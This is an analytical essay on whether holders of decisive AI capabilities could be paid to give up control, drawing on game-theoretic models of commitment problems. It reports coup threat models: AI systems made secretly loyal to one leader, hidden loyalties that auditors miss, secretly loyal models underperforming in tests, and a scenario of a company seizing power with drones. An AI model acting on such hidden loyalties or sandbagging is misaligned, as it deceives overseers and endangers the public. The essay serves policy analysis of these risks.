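# Paying the holders of decisive AI capabilities to give up control

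## What a buyout of power would exchange

A buyout of power is an agreement in which someone gives up the power to govern others in return for wealth and safety. Individual rulers and whole ruling classes have sometimes given up power on such terms. A few people or organisations may come to control advanced AI systems strong enough to let them govern everyone else, and the rest of the world might then prefer to buy them out rather than fight them or live under their rule.

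### How AI could put a few people in charge

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute for AI strategy, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to turn up. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The country could not function without the people who had stopped cooperating. If AI can do those people's jobs, their refusal to cooperate no longer limits a government's power.

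Forethought names three ways the check could disappear. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a few leaders. A president with an army of robots would not need soldiers' consent, and Davidson points out that under current law it might be legal to build such robots to obey the commander-in-chief. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on until one was running the army's drones. The third is exclusive access, where a handful of executives or officials have the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and everyone else has something much weaker. These reinforce one another. For instance, an auditor with weaker AI is unlikely to find a hidden loyalty that stronger AI put there.

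The plotters also wouldn't need most of the army. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' task is to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. A tenth of an automated force, secretly loyal to one man, may be enough if the rest does nothing in a constitutional crisis.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the victor is a company. Its AI automates AI research, then most other work. The company replaces its own staff, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, disables the country's key military and government officials, and announces that he is acting head of state.

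This argument rests on incentives and technical possibility. In April 2025, Forethought judged that the danger would come from AI far more capable than any that then existed, and that the deception developers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover. Nobody is known to hold a decisive capability today, but the likely candidates are heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior officers. The remedies in Forethought's report, such as audits for hidden loyalties and military AI from several suppliers, would have to be in place before one of them gained such a capability. A buyout is a possible remedy if they are not, and people could agree to one in advance.

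### A company head and a public body

Suppose the head of an AI company controls a system that no government can match. Several states have set up a public body to buy her out, and it offers her fifty billion dollars and legal immunity for how she gained that control. In return, she hands over the system's files, the machines that run it, and the authority to instruct it.

She is the *holder* of the decisive capability and would be the seller, though a company or a government could also be a holder. The public body is the *buyer*. She would sell *control*, the power to decide what the capability does and so to set rules for others. Control is worth so much because it comes with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined. The promise about the courts is an *exit guarantee*, a promise of safety, immunity or property that a ruler gets in return for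 leaving office. The fifty billion is a *secure fortune* only if she can count on keeping it after she gives up the power to defend it.

That last condition is hard to guarantee. Nobody can take her money before the handover, but afterwards the buyer or the states behind it can. A new majority might tax the fortune away, or decide that her immunity does not cover some particular crime. She can foresee this, so she discounts the offer, perhaps to very little. Doubling it to a hundred billion does not obviously help, since the larger promise is as easy to break and more tempting to break. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party would gain from making a promise but nobody can believe it, because the party will later gain from breaking it. The economist Daron Acemoglu has built a formal model of it.

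The buyer also has a commitment problem. The company head might keep a copy of the system, or the system might have a hidden loyalty to her that the buyer's inspectors cannot find, leaving her with the control that the public body paid for. She might instead ask openly to keep some power as security, such as a veto or a means of shutting down the system she sold. This *retained power* makes the buyer's promise to her easier to believe, but it leaves the buyer with less than it paid for.

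Forethought lists heads of state among likely coup leaders, so a government that buys control from a company may become the next holder. A buyout therefore only ends the problem if the buyer has to answer to somebody else. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) quotes Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as concerned that one government alone could abuse the technology. He is unsure about "handing over" but open to "some kind of joint governance" with the right coalition of elected governments.

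### Being rich and being in charge

A claim to wealth is different from a claim to govern, though the same person often has both. A rich person owns things under rules that other people make and courts enforce, while the holder of a decisive capability makes the rules. Most democracies let almost anyone sell a house or shares but forbid the sale of votes. The rationale, which Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) mentions in passing, is that political influence should not follow wealth. People have not always separated the two. For example, a feudal baron's land came with the right to hold a court over the people who lived on it.

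Two American proposals from 2026 treat wealth and control differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated the idea that leading AI companies should give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The public would get some of the money, and the companies' leaders would go on making the decisions. A buyout would do nearly the opposite, paying the leaders to give up control. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a seven-member commission that would use the voting shares to block decisions it thought harmful. The bill would thus take both wealth and much of the control without compensation. David Sacks, formerly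 President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the transfer of control, warning that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Money and power are harder to separate than these cases suggest. Money already buys influence, and it would buy more if AI did most of the work, because a rich person could then carry out large projects without persuading anyone to help. A fortune big enough to tempt a holder might also let her rebuild what she sold. So the buyer has to consider what the money can be spent on, and may want to limit some purchases, such as computing hardware.

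A buyout can also resemble a bribe or a ransom. A bribe pays an official to use an office in a certain way and leaves the official in it, able to sell later decisions, whereas a buyout transfers the office itself. (The resemblance is closer when the holder is a president or a general, because the power was never theirs to sell.) A ransom pays someone to return what they took or to refrain from some harm, and the recipient usually keeps the means of doing it again. "Ransom" seems the wrong word if the company head built her system lawfully and hands over all of it, but it is hard to find another if she first used it to depose a government and then named her price. Some people object well before that point. One reader, commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal to govern advanced AI through widely held shares, rejects extra influence for founders and early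 investors on grounds of fairness and incentives, and is hardly happier with extremely high returns alone.

The closest legal parallel to a buyout is compensation for expropriated property. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. Lawfare describes a case in which the AI company xAI invoked the clause against a California disclosure rule. But an owner facing expropriation cannot refuse, and in a dispute a court decides what the property was worth. A buyout needs the holder's consent, because beyond some point nobody can compel her, and the payment has to cover what governing is worth to her, which has no market price.

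Until that point a government can still take an AI company by law or by force, and some people want it to. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* argued for this in October 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says a dispute earlier that year between the Department of War and Anthropic over military uses of AI brought the question to public attention. A holder who might lose everything to the state has a reason to accept less in a buyout, though the strength of that reason depends on when the parties negotiate.

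### Three moments for a deal

*While nobody knows who will lead.* Forethought's essay on early agreements imagines the United States and China, each with an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000 (economists call this logarithmic utility). A side whose chance of winning is *p* should then be indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed

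10,000^*p* × 1^(1−*p*) = 10^(4*p*) units.

At even odds this comes to 100. An equal split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much, so both should sign.

The same formula shows that the room for agreement shrinks as the front-runner's chance of winning rises. The front-runner's *reservation price* is the smallest payment at which it would rather sell than hold on. At a 92% chance, that price is about 4,800 units, so an offer of half the total, 5,000, is still just enough. At 99% it is about 9,100. At certainty it is the full 10,000, and the other side can't offer anything better than holding on.

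Much of this result comes from the assumed dislike of risk. A side that cared only about the number of units would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 and have no reason to take the split. The formula also counts only resources and leaves out any desire to rule. Still, the general point that people who may lose have a reason to insure themselves holds under many other assumptions. Forethought's coup report also relies on this point when it argues that even powerful leaders should favour protections against a coup while they don't know who will be in a position to stage one. It adds that many potential holders may be opportunists who would seize power only if the chance fell to them. Such people give up little by ruling it out early.

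An early deal is weak because it has to hold even after one side wins. Forethought's essay points out that a side confident it could take nearly everything by breaking the agreement has a strong reason to break it, and that sanctions or a damaged reputation will not deter a party that others will soon be unable to punish.

*When one party is ahead but others can still stop it*, there is a recognisable seller, and she has something to fear. Regulators could close her company or rivals could sabotage her data centres, and a protected fortune would be better for her than either. The essay suggests that great powers might prolong this stage on purpose, each keeping a way to disable the other's systems. Its precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both sides stayed vulnerable. The arrangement depends on each side being able to see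 what the other has, but the relevant technologies may be easy to build up in secret. Executives could even have a secretly loyal model underperform in tests. A buyer might therefore believe that it can still stop the holder when it no longer can. Pressure is also dangerous. In Forethought's scenario, the attempt to break up the company sets off the drones.

Once the advantage is decisive, threats no longer work, and it makes little sense to offer wealth to someone who could take it. The offer would have to be something force cannot extract, perhaps a good name or relief from the work and danger of ruling. Whether that is enough would depend on the character of one person or a small group, which is a poor basis for a plan. Guarantees do become easier to arrange, though, because a holder with that much power can design her own before she leaves.

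### Two questions

A buyout depends on whether the holder would accept any price and whether both sides would keep the bargain afterwards. One condition can be met without the other. In Forethought's example, the price is easiest to agree on at the start, when the agreement is furthest from being carried out and least certain to be kept.

No AI buyout of this kind is on record. OpenAI's restructuring shifted control, leaving the nonprofit with total control in only a narrow area according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), but OpenAI had no decisive advantage to sell. Most of the evidence is therefore by analogy, from formal models, laboratory games, and the histories of rulers and ruling classes who took payment. Those rulers depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and some, like the officers in Ghana, left because these people would no longer cooperate. A holder with a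 loyal AI workforce would not be under that pressure, so she may ask for more than past rulers accepted.

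## Formal models of why the promises fail

Suppose a dictator takes so much from a country's farmers that they stop growing anything his men can find. If he left, they would grow far more, and out of the increase they could pay him more than he takes now and still be richer themselves. Since both sides would gain, we need to explain why people don't routinely buy out bad rulers.

The reasoning extends the economist Ronald Coase's theorem about property, which says that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the most productive arrangement, whoever owned what at the start. The *political Coase theorem* claims that if the parties can enforce their bargains, societies reach efficient arrangements whoever holds power, because those who gain from a change can pay those who lose. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) finds limited versions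 of this claim in the work of Gary Becker, who thought that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, and of Donald Wittman, who thought that democracies generally arrive at them.

Acemoglu himself considers the theorem a poor guide to what governments do, and his plainest evidence is Korea. In 1950 income in the North and the South was about the same, roughly $770 a head. Half a century later, on Angus Maddison's estimates, it was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. The North's leaders may at first have believed sincerely in central planning. But by the 1980s its failure was obvious, they kept it anyway, and Acemoglu concludes that they were looking after themselves. This is good evidence that a country can stay in a ruinous arrangement for decades when a better one is available. It is weaker evidence about why nobody made a deal, since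 many things might have stopped one. For that Acemoglu offers a model. (Economists have also tested the theorem in the laboratory.)

### A ruler who can take everything

The model has one ruler and a large number of identical citizens, and it runs for infinitely many periods. In each period, a citizen decides how much effort to put in and whether to work in the open or in hiding. Work in the open produces more, but the ruler can take all of that output and none of what citizens produce in hiding. He also collects an income *R* from natural resources, whatever the citizens do.

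Effort *e* produces e^(1−α) in the open and b^α × e^(1−α) in hiding, where *b* is less than 1. In both cases it costs the citizen (1−α)e. A citizen who chooses the best level of effort nets α in the open, if nobody taxes it away, and αb in hiding. The country therefore loses α(1−b) in each period when people hide.

The problem arises because citizens work before the ruler sets the tax. At the start of any period, the ruler can permanently give up power. After that, no one replaces him, no one can tax the citizens again, and the citizens decide at the end of each period how much to pay him.

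Acemoglu first supposes that somebody can enforce contracts. He shows in Proposition 2 that one reliable promise is then enough, whichever side makes it. If the ruler can bind himself to a fixed tax, he stays in power, and the citizens work in the open at the best level of effort because they keep everything they produce beyond the tax. If instead the citizens can bind themselves to a stream of payments, he leaves, and they work just as hard. Bargaining strength affects how the two sides share the gain but not its size, so the political Coase theorem holds. The second arrangement is a buyout, and it requires only the citizens to be able to bind themselves, because in this model a ruler who gives up power cannot take it back.

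Acemoglu then removes the enforcement. He looks for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others and nobody's behaviour depends on what people did in the past. At the end of a period the ruler takes everything, because restraint would gain him nothing later. The citizens expect this and hide. If the ruler left instead, the citizens would have nothing to gain by paying him at the end of the period, and he would have given up *R* for nothing, so he stays. This is the only Markov perfect equilibrium (Proposition 3), although a bargain could make the ruler and the citizens all better off.

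Acemoglu calls this a *double commitment problem*. A ruler who keeps his power can't make a binding promise, because he controls the state, which normally enforces contracts. Citizens can't make a binding promise to a ruler who has left, because "the former rulers no longer possess the political power to enforce such promises". Nobody in the model is misinformed. Even if the citizens are sincere when they make the offer, the ruler is right to refuse it, because he knows they will prefer to break their promise once he has given up power.

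### What the deal would be worth

With α = 0.5, b = 0.5 and R = 0.1, citizens who work in the open produce 1 and expend effort worth 0.5. Adding the income from natural resources leaves 0.6 a period for the ruler and the citizens to share. Citizens who hide produce 0.5 and expend effort worth 0.25. They keep the other 0.25 and the ruler gets the 0.1 from natural resources, so the country's total is 0.35.

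| | Ruler | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Buyout at the lowest price | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Buyout with the gain split evenly | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Buyout at the highest price | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

An enforceable deal could therefore pay him up to α(1−b) + R = 0.35 a period without leaving the citizens worse off than they are in hiding. That is three and a half times his present income, but he can't count on any of it without enforcement.

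### When repetition helps

The Markov assumption is restrictive, because people do remember the past. If citizens work in the open only as long as the ruler has kept his tax moderate, he would lose future income by raising it. Suppose the moderate tax gives him 0.35 a period. He could seize the whole output, 1.1, at any time, but the citizens would then hide forever and he would collect only 0.1 a period. His choice depends on his *discount factor* β, the value today of one unit of income a period from now. At β = 0.75 he is indifferent, because moderation is worth 0.35/(1 − 0.75) = 1.4 and seizure is worth 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 1.4. A more patient ruler, with a higher β, keeps to the moderate tax.

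Rivals may also overthrow him. If they do so with probability *q* in each period, repetition can support the efficient outcome, by Acemoglu's Proposition 4, when

1 − β(1 − q) ≤ α(1 − b).

With these numbers, β must be at least 0.75 when q = 0 and about 0.83 when q = 0.1. Once q passes 0.25, no amount of patience is enough, because a ruler who will probably be gone soon has little reason to care about later harvests. When q = 0 and β is between about 0.71 and 0.75, some cooperation is still possible. Citizens can work in the open but limit their effort so that there is never enough on hand to tempt the ruler.

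The ruler best able to restrain himself is a patient one whom nobody can overthrow. If he and the citizens have settled on a tax of 0.35, the country already produces all it can, so a buyout would create no gain to share. The citizens may still want him gone, but the model leaves that out because its citizens care only about what they consume and how hard they work.

An insecure ruler is easier to buy out. At β = 0.85 and q = 0.2, the two sides can't sustain any cooperation while he rules, and a lasting, enforceable payment of about 0.047 a period would be worth as much to him as an income of 0.1 that he may lose at any moment. Acemoglu's solution doesn't show this because he also discounts the payments for the risk of overthrow, which a ruler no longer faces once he has left.

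### The ruler who has left

Proposition 4 concerns a ruler who stays in power. He remains moderate because the citizens can go back into hiding. A ruler who has left has no comparable threat against them, since he can't tax them or withhold anything they want. Each time a payment is due, they would rather keep the money, however long the arrangement lasts and however patient they are.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example with the same structure. Each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. In many repeated dealings, people can keep each other honest by rewarding cooperation and punishing betrayal. That fails here because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't punish it. Likewise, a ruler who has sold his power can't retaliate if the buyers break their promises.

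It would be different if he could come back. Acemoglu's model rules this out, but it is easy to add. Suppose that after a missed payment the former ruler gets one attempt to regain power, which succeeds with probability *r*. If it succeeds, the citizens go back into hiding and lose 0.35 a period compared with paying nobody. If it fails, they never have to pay him again. They will then keep up a payment *S* as long as

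S ≤ 0.35 × β × r.

At β = 0.9, a guaranteed return to power would secure payments of up to about 0.315. A one-in-three chance would secure about 0.105, slightly more than he got by ruling. So he wouldn't need to keep much power to make the citizens' promise believable, but they would be living alongside a former ruler with a one-in-three chance of taking the country back.

### Bargains that change who is strong

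Political scientists reached a similar result by asking why wars happen. War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for their failure to reach it involves a state whose strength is growing. State A would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period on with the higher probability p₂. State B would leave A alone if A could promise to be undemanding later. But A will then be strong enough to ask for more, and no authority above the two can hold it to its word. The most A can do is to give B everything in the present period. B prefers to attack at once if

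δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the discount factor, playing the same part as β above, and *c* is B's cost of fighting. The shift doesn't have to be dramatic. Let the disputed benefits be worth 1 a period, with δ = 0.9 and c = 2. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.4, war is worth 5 to B and the best peace A can credibly offer is worth 4.6. B need not expect A ever to attack it. What B wants to avoid is the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger.

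In a buyout, the bargain itself shifts power, and Fearon considers this kind of case too. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have contributed to the war. But any holder of decisive AI capabilities would have the same worry about handing over control.

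Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, brings several such cases under one condition. Two sides share a flow of benefits with a total present value of *B*. At time *t*, each could use its power to secure something for itself, worth M₁(t) to side 1 and M₂(t) to side 2, though using power this way destroys part of the benefits. Side 1 is growing stronger. The most it can credibly offer is everything available today, plus whatever will be left in future after it has taken what it could then get by force. If side 2 can secure more than that now, it won't wait. Rearranging gives the condition under which bargaining breaks down:

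δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side measures how much power moves to side 1 in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus, which is the whole minus what the two could secure separately.

In a buyout, side 1 is the buyer and side 2 is the holder, who can go on ruling if there is no deal. In Acemoglu's example, the ruler's income of 0.1 a period is worth 2 to him at a discount factor of 0.95. Once he has gone, the citizens can keep all future output, so they can credibly offer him only output from the present period, which is at most 1.1. He refuses, although the buyout would have created gains worth 5. If the citizens could borrow against those gains, they could pay him the 2 at once. Powell notes in a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that access to capital markets or help from third parties eases the problem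 for this reason.

It is less clear how often this mechanism operates outside the models. Powell's best statistical evidence comes from Rui de Figueiredo's study of the line-item veto, which lets American state governors strike single items from a budget. De Figueiredo found support for the idea that a party that usually holds the governorship but controls the legislature only temporarily gives the governor this veto to protect its policies from the next legislature. People who expect to lose power therefore seem willing to give something up for protection. But Powell thinks the finding has limited relevance where institutions are weak, and he leaves open how important shifting power is in general.

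Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting would resolve the commitment problem. That gap is serious in an account of war but matters less for a buyout, because a holder who turns down an offer can keep control without fighting anyone.

### Smaller steps and weaker buyers

If large shifts in power make bargains fail, the parties might try smaller shifts. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where holding more territory makes a state more likely to win a war. The states never fight if small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly. One side cedes territory gradually, and it accepts each loss because it benefits from what it still holds in the meantime. The more patient the states, the less territory changes hands in each round.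 This suggests that a buyout could transfer control in stages, slowly if the holder is patient, with the holder still benefiting from her remaining control at every stage.

The peace can break down when a single step, such as capturing a mountain pass, causes a jump in a state's strength. In Fearon's model even a small jump can be enough, which Powell finds too pessimistic. He calculates that if fighting would destroy a share *d* of the benefits, only a jump of at least d/(1−d) in the chance of winning makes war certain between patient states. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

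Another approach is to make the buyer's gain in power smaller. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a state that is about to become stronger doesn't give up some of its new strength to reassure the other. He proves that if states can trade the sources of power, they never fight, however fast power would otherwise have shifted. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States agreed to limits that required it to scrap ships, even though its navy was growing quickly. A buyout contract could similarly keep the buyer from ever acquiring the whole capability by requiring the parties to destroy the system or divide control of it among several bodies.

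Chadefaux also lists the obstacles. Knowledge and experience usually can't be given up. Some sources of power, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, come only in large units. And if the benefits the parties divide are also a source of power, as money is, war becomes possible again when one side values the future much less than the other.

### Selling a decisive AI system

A public body that offers the company head fifty billion dollars and legal immunity for control of her system faces a harder bargain from the start than the citizens in Acemoglu's example. Their ruler wants their work, and he loses it when he drives them into hiding. If AI does most of the work, a country's income comes to resemble *R*, which the ruler collects whatever the citizens do. If *R* = 10 in the example and everything else stays the same, the ruler has 10 without a deal and at most 10.25 with one. A gain of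 at most 2.5% gives him little reason to trust the citizens with his whole income.

Suppose she accepts anyway, and the public body pays in yearly instalments. Like Acemoglu's citizens, it can stop paying. Ordinarily a creditor can sue, and the police will enforce the court's judgment. But once she hands over the system, the public body or the states behind it control the decisive capability, so no court can force them to pay.

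A new majority might also disown the deal. Powell says one reason political bargainers can't commit themselves is that one Congress can't bind another. He adds, in the later chapter, that this may be more than a quirk of constitutional law. Citizens could vote today on how to divide everything their country will ever produce, but the vote would not hold once power among them had shifted. The company head's immunity is especially vulnerable to this because, unlike money, it can't be handed over in full on the day of the sale. Other people have to keep leaving her alone for the rest of her life.

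Acemoglu's model assumes that the ruler's departure is complete, so it also leaves out the copy that the company head might keep. Even without a copy, her engineers will remember how they built the system. Chadefaux partly addresses this problem. He argues that intangible strengths such as knowledge mostly matter in combination with material ones, so limiting a party's equipment can limit its power. A hidden copy is not much use without a great many computers to run it, and computers are easier to find and count than files. In a staged handover, data centres can change hands one at a time, but the files arrive all at once, and if the buyer already has enough machines, receiving the files would suddenly increase its power.

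A secret copy would also do little to make the buyer pay. It might let the seller recover power after a default, but it can't deter a buyer that doesn't know about it, and if she reveals it, she has broken the contract. Even the suspicion that she kept a copy gives a respectable excuse to a buyer that wants to stop paying.

The holder might prefer to keep the system and promise to use it gently. This is the ruler's half of the double commitment problem, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines it for the United States. A believable promise of restraint looks difficult if adversaries are very confident that the country would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, though it may be possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. The prospects are better if adversaries are unsure, because the promise then only has to keep their fear below the level at which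 they would start a preventive war. A buyout has to meet a harder standard, because a holder who gives up everything needs more than to be less worried.

The timing of guarantees also matters. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligent AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one of them gets there. At that stage the states still have something to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between humans and AI systems, so it is only a parallel, but the bargain has the same structure. A commitment device is most likely to work if the parties create it while the side that is losing strength still has leverage, because later it would have to bind someone who can outthink whoever enforces it. In a buyout the holder loses her leverage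 at the moment of sale, so her guarantees have to be working before she hands anything over.

The models point to four possible substitutes for the missing enforcement. Payment in advance leaves no instalments for the buyer to stop, but it can't cover immunity, the buyer has to raise the whole sum at once, and the seller then has less reason to complete the handover honestly. Outside enforcement requires someone who can still compel the buyer after the sale, such as a coalition of other states or perhaps an AI system built to carry out the terms. Constitutional protection for former rulers helps only where governments obey the constitution. Reputation can work if the buyer expects to deal with other holders who will see how it treated the first, but the citizens in Acemoglu's model never deal with another ruler, so they gain nothing from a reputation for keeping promises. Retained power gives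 the seller a way to punish a default. In the example above, a one-in-three chance of returning to power was enough, though the public may well consider that too high.

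## Models of the price, and of what offering it encourages

Even if both sides could rely on every promise, a buyout would fail if the holder wanted more than the buyer had. How much she wants depends partly on her chances without a deal and partly on her tastes, and simple utility models can put rough numbers on both. Paying holders to give up control also gives other people who know about the payments a new reason to become holders.

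### How the price rises with the lead

Forethought models a race between the United States and China in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. The leader's price for giving up control rises with its chance of winning. The table compares a leader with logarithmic utility to one with *linear* values, for which doubling the resources doubles their value.

| Chance of winning | Price with logarithmic utility | Price with linear values | Surplus if both sides are logarithmic |
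|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 9,500 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 879 |

The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets the least it would accept. The leader's minimum makes up almost all of what is subtracted. At 90% to 10%, a loser with logarithmic values would settle for 2.5 units, so even a leader with linear values could find a deal. But this deal would give it at least nine-tenths of all resources, so it isn't obvious that the leader would have given up power.

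A leader with logarithmic utility would accept an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 92.5%. On the scale Forethought uses (logarithms to base 10), winning is worth 4 more than losing, while having 10,000 units is worth only 0.3 more than having 5,000. The leader therefore does better to give up half if its chance of losing is greater than 0.3/4, or 7.5%.

Forethought also proves that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, even when nobody knows which way the odds will move. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance today, and next year's news will make it either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 now. Next year it will be about 8,409 if the chance falls to 80% and zero if it rises to 100%, for an average of about 4,204.

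The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, a deal today gives the leader 6,989 units, while waiting gives it an even chance of 5,789 or 10,000, which a leader with logarithmic utility values at about 7,609. The other side gets 3,011 units if it settles today, while waiting gives it a gamble worth about 65. It could offer the leader 7,700 now, and both would be better off than if they waited. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to settle early whatever the odds, with the weaker side giving up more to secure the early deal.

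If a buyer announces in advance that it will pay holders whatever it takes, it would reward each side for pulling ahead, because going from a 50% chance to a 90% chance raises the leader's minimum payment fortyfold. An agreement signed at even odds gives each side 5,000 whoever later takes the lead, so neither side gains by racing if somebody can enforce the agreement.

### What is left to offer a certain winner

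A holder who is certain to win could take any wealth the buyer offered, so the buyer can bargain only with safety, legitimacy and an end to conflict.

The same formula can be used to value safety. Suppose a holder is certain to win, but ruling carries a 5% risk that a rival or a bodyguard will one day leave her with 1 unit. Her position is then the same as that of someone with a 95% chance of winning, and with logarithmic utility she would accept a secure 6,310 units instead. A holder with linear utility would give up only 500 units to remove the same risk. Both can also gain from an end to conflict. If holding on by force would destroy a fifth of what she rules, 8,000 units in peace are as good as victory. Legitimacy is harder to quantify, but part of its value may be that people who accept a settlement are less likely to plot against her.

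Suppose a broken promise would leave the holder with 1 unit, as losing would. A promise of the entire 10,000 that has a 90% chance of being kept is then exactly as attractive to her as a 90% chance of winning. So no payment within the 10,000 can persuade her to accept a promise that is less likely to be kept than she is to win, whether she is a linear or a logarithmic holder. Even when the promise is more likely to be kept, doubt raises her price. A logarithmic holder with a 90% chance of winning wants 3,981 units if she trusts the buyer completely, and about 6,160 if she thinks there is a 5% chance of default.

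So the commitment problem also raises the price. If a buyer announces a generous payment years ahead but may well have a different government when it falls due, a holder who is nearly sure of winning might give up nothing in return.

### When control is worth something in itself

Up to this point the holder has wanted only resources. Suppose that she also likes being in charge, and that her utility is

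ln(wealth) + K while she is in control, and ln(wealth) afterwards.

If she has 10 units of wealth while in control, she will sell for any payment that leaves her with at least 10 × e^K units. That is about 74 units at K = 2, about 1,484 at K = 5, and about 10,966 at K = 7, where the amount exceeds all the wealth there is. K = 2.3 means she enjoys ruling as much as she would enjoy being ten times richer.

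The values of K here are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured K for a person in this position, and laboratory experiments on what people will pay to keep control involve far smaller stakes. It may also be wrong to add a taste for power to a taste for money in this way, because some people may not regard the two as exchangeable at all.

Still, the formula shows that the price is a multiple of the wealth the holder already has. If she has 10 units, her price is affordable as long as K is below about 6.9. If she has 1,000 units, the limit falls to 2.3. Buying out the head of a company that has taken in trillions would therefore cost much more than buying out a salaried general who is equally fond of power.

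An early deal can work even when both sides strongly want power. Suppose each side in the two-power race would gain K = 7 from ruling. At even odds, each gives up only a 50% chance of ruling, and its price is 100 × e^3.5, or about 3,312 units, so both could accept an even split of the 10,000 units available. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, its price is more than two million units. An offer meant for people who love power therefore has to reach them while they still expect that they might lose, because an offer made after the race is decided will work only on a winner who never much wanted to rule.

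### Does abundance make sharing easier?

Advanced AI might make everyone so rich that there is little point in seizing anything. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler imagines two parties who each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10% has two hundred times what it started with. In his scenario, billionaires are still the richest and build starships, but even the poorest have orbital spacecraft. Drexler thinks that taking more than a reasonable share adds little to anyone's utility and invites conflict in which the taker could lose the rest.

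Drexler's argument depends mostly on the risk of conflict. In a logarithmic model, the benefit of having 90% instead of 50% is the same however large the total is. Growth changes how much a party risks by trying to take the larger share. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with what it had at the start. If the total grows by 50%, trying to take 90% beats accepting half when the attempt has more than a 41% chance of success. If the total grows a thousandfold, the attempt needs a better than 92% chance. The argument is therefore a good one against people who are unsure of winning, but it has much less force against a holder whose advantage is already decisive.

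A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that the logarithmic model describes people poorly across such a range. The model treats going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to going from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would care far more about the first. If so, extra money loses its value to them faster than the model assumes. This strengthens Drexler's case for sharing, but it makes control harder to buy, because a holder who already has all the money she could want may refuse every offer even if she likes power only mildly.

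Growth doesn't necessarily help the buyer in the illustration with K either. If the economy and the holder's own fortune both grow a thousandfold, so does her price, which then takes the same share of the total. The buyer gains only from growth that the holder would miss if she refused to sell, for instance because other people would not work with her.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) doubts that people's wants run out. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more shrines to herself, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than her rival has. Ideological aims can be just as open-ended. As evidence, the paper estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return. This suggests that even very rich people still have other uses for their money. Forethought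 treats the figures as weak evidence, and they are weaker still for a buyout, since a low rate of giving doesn't show whether billionaires would trade power for money.

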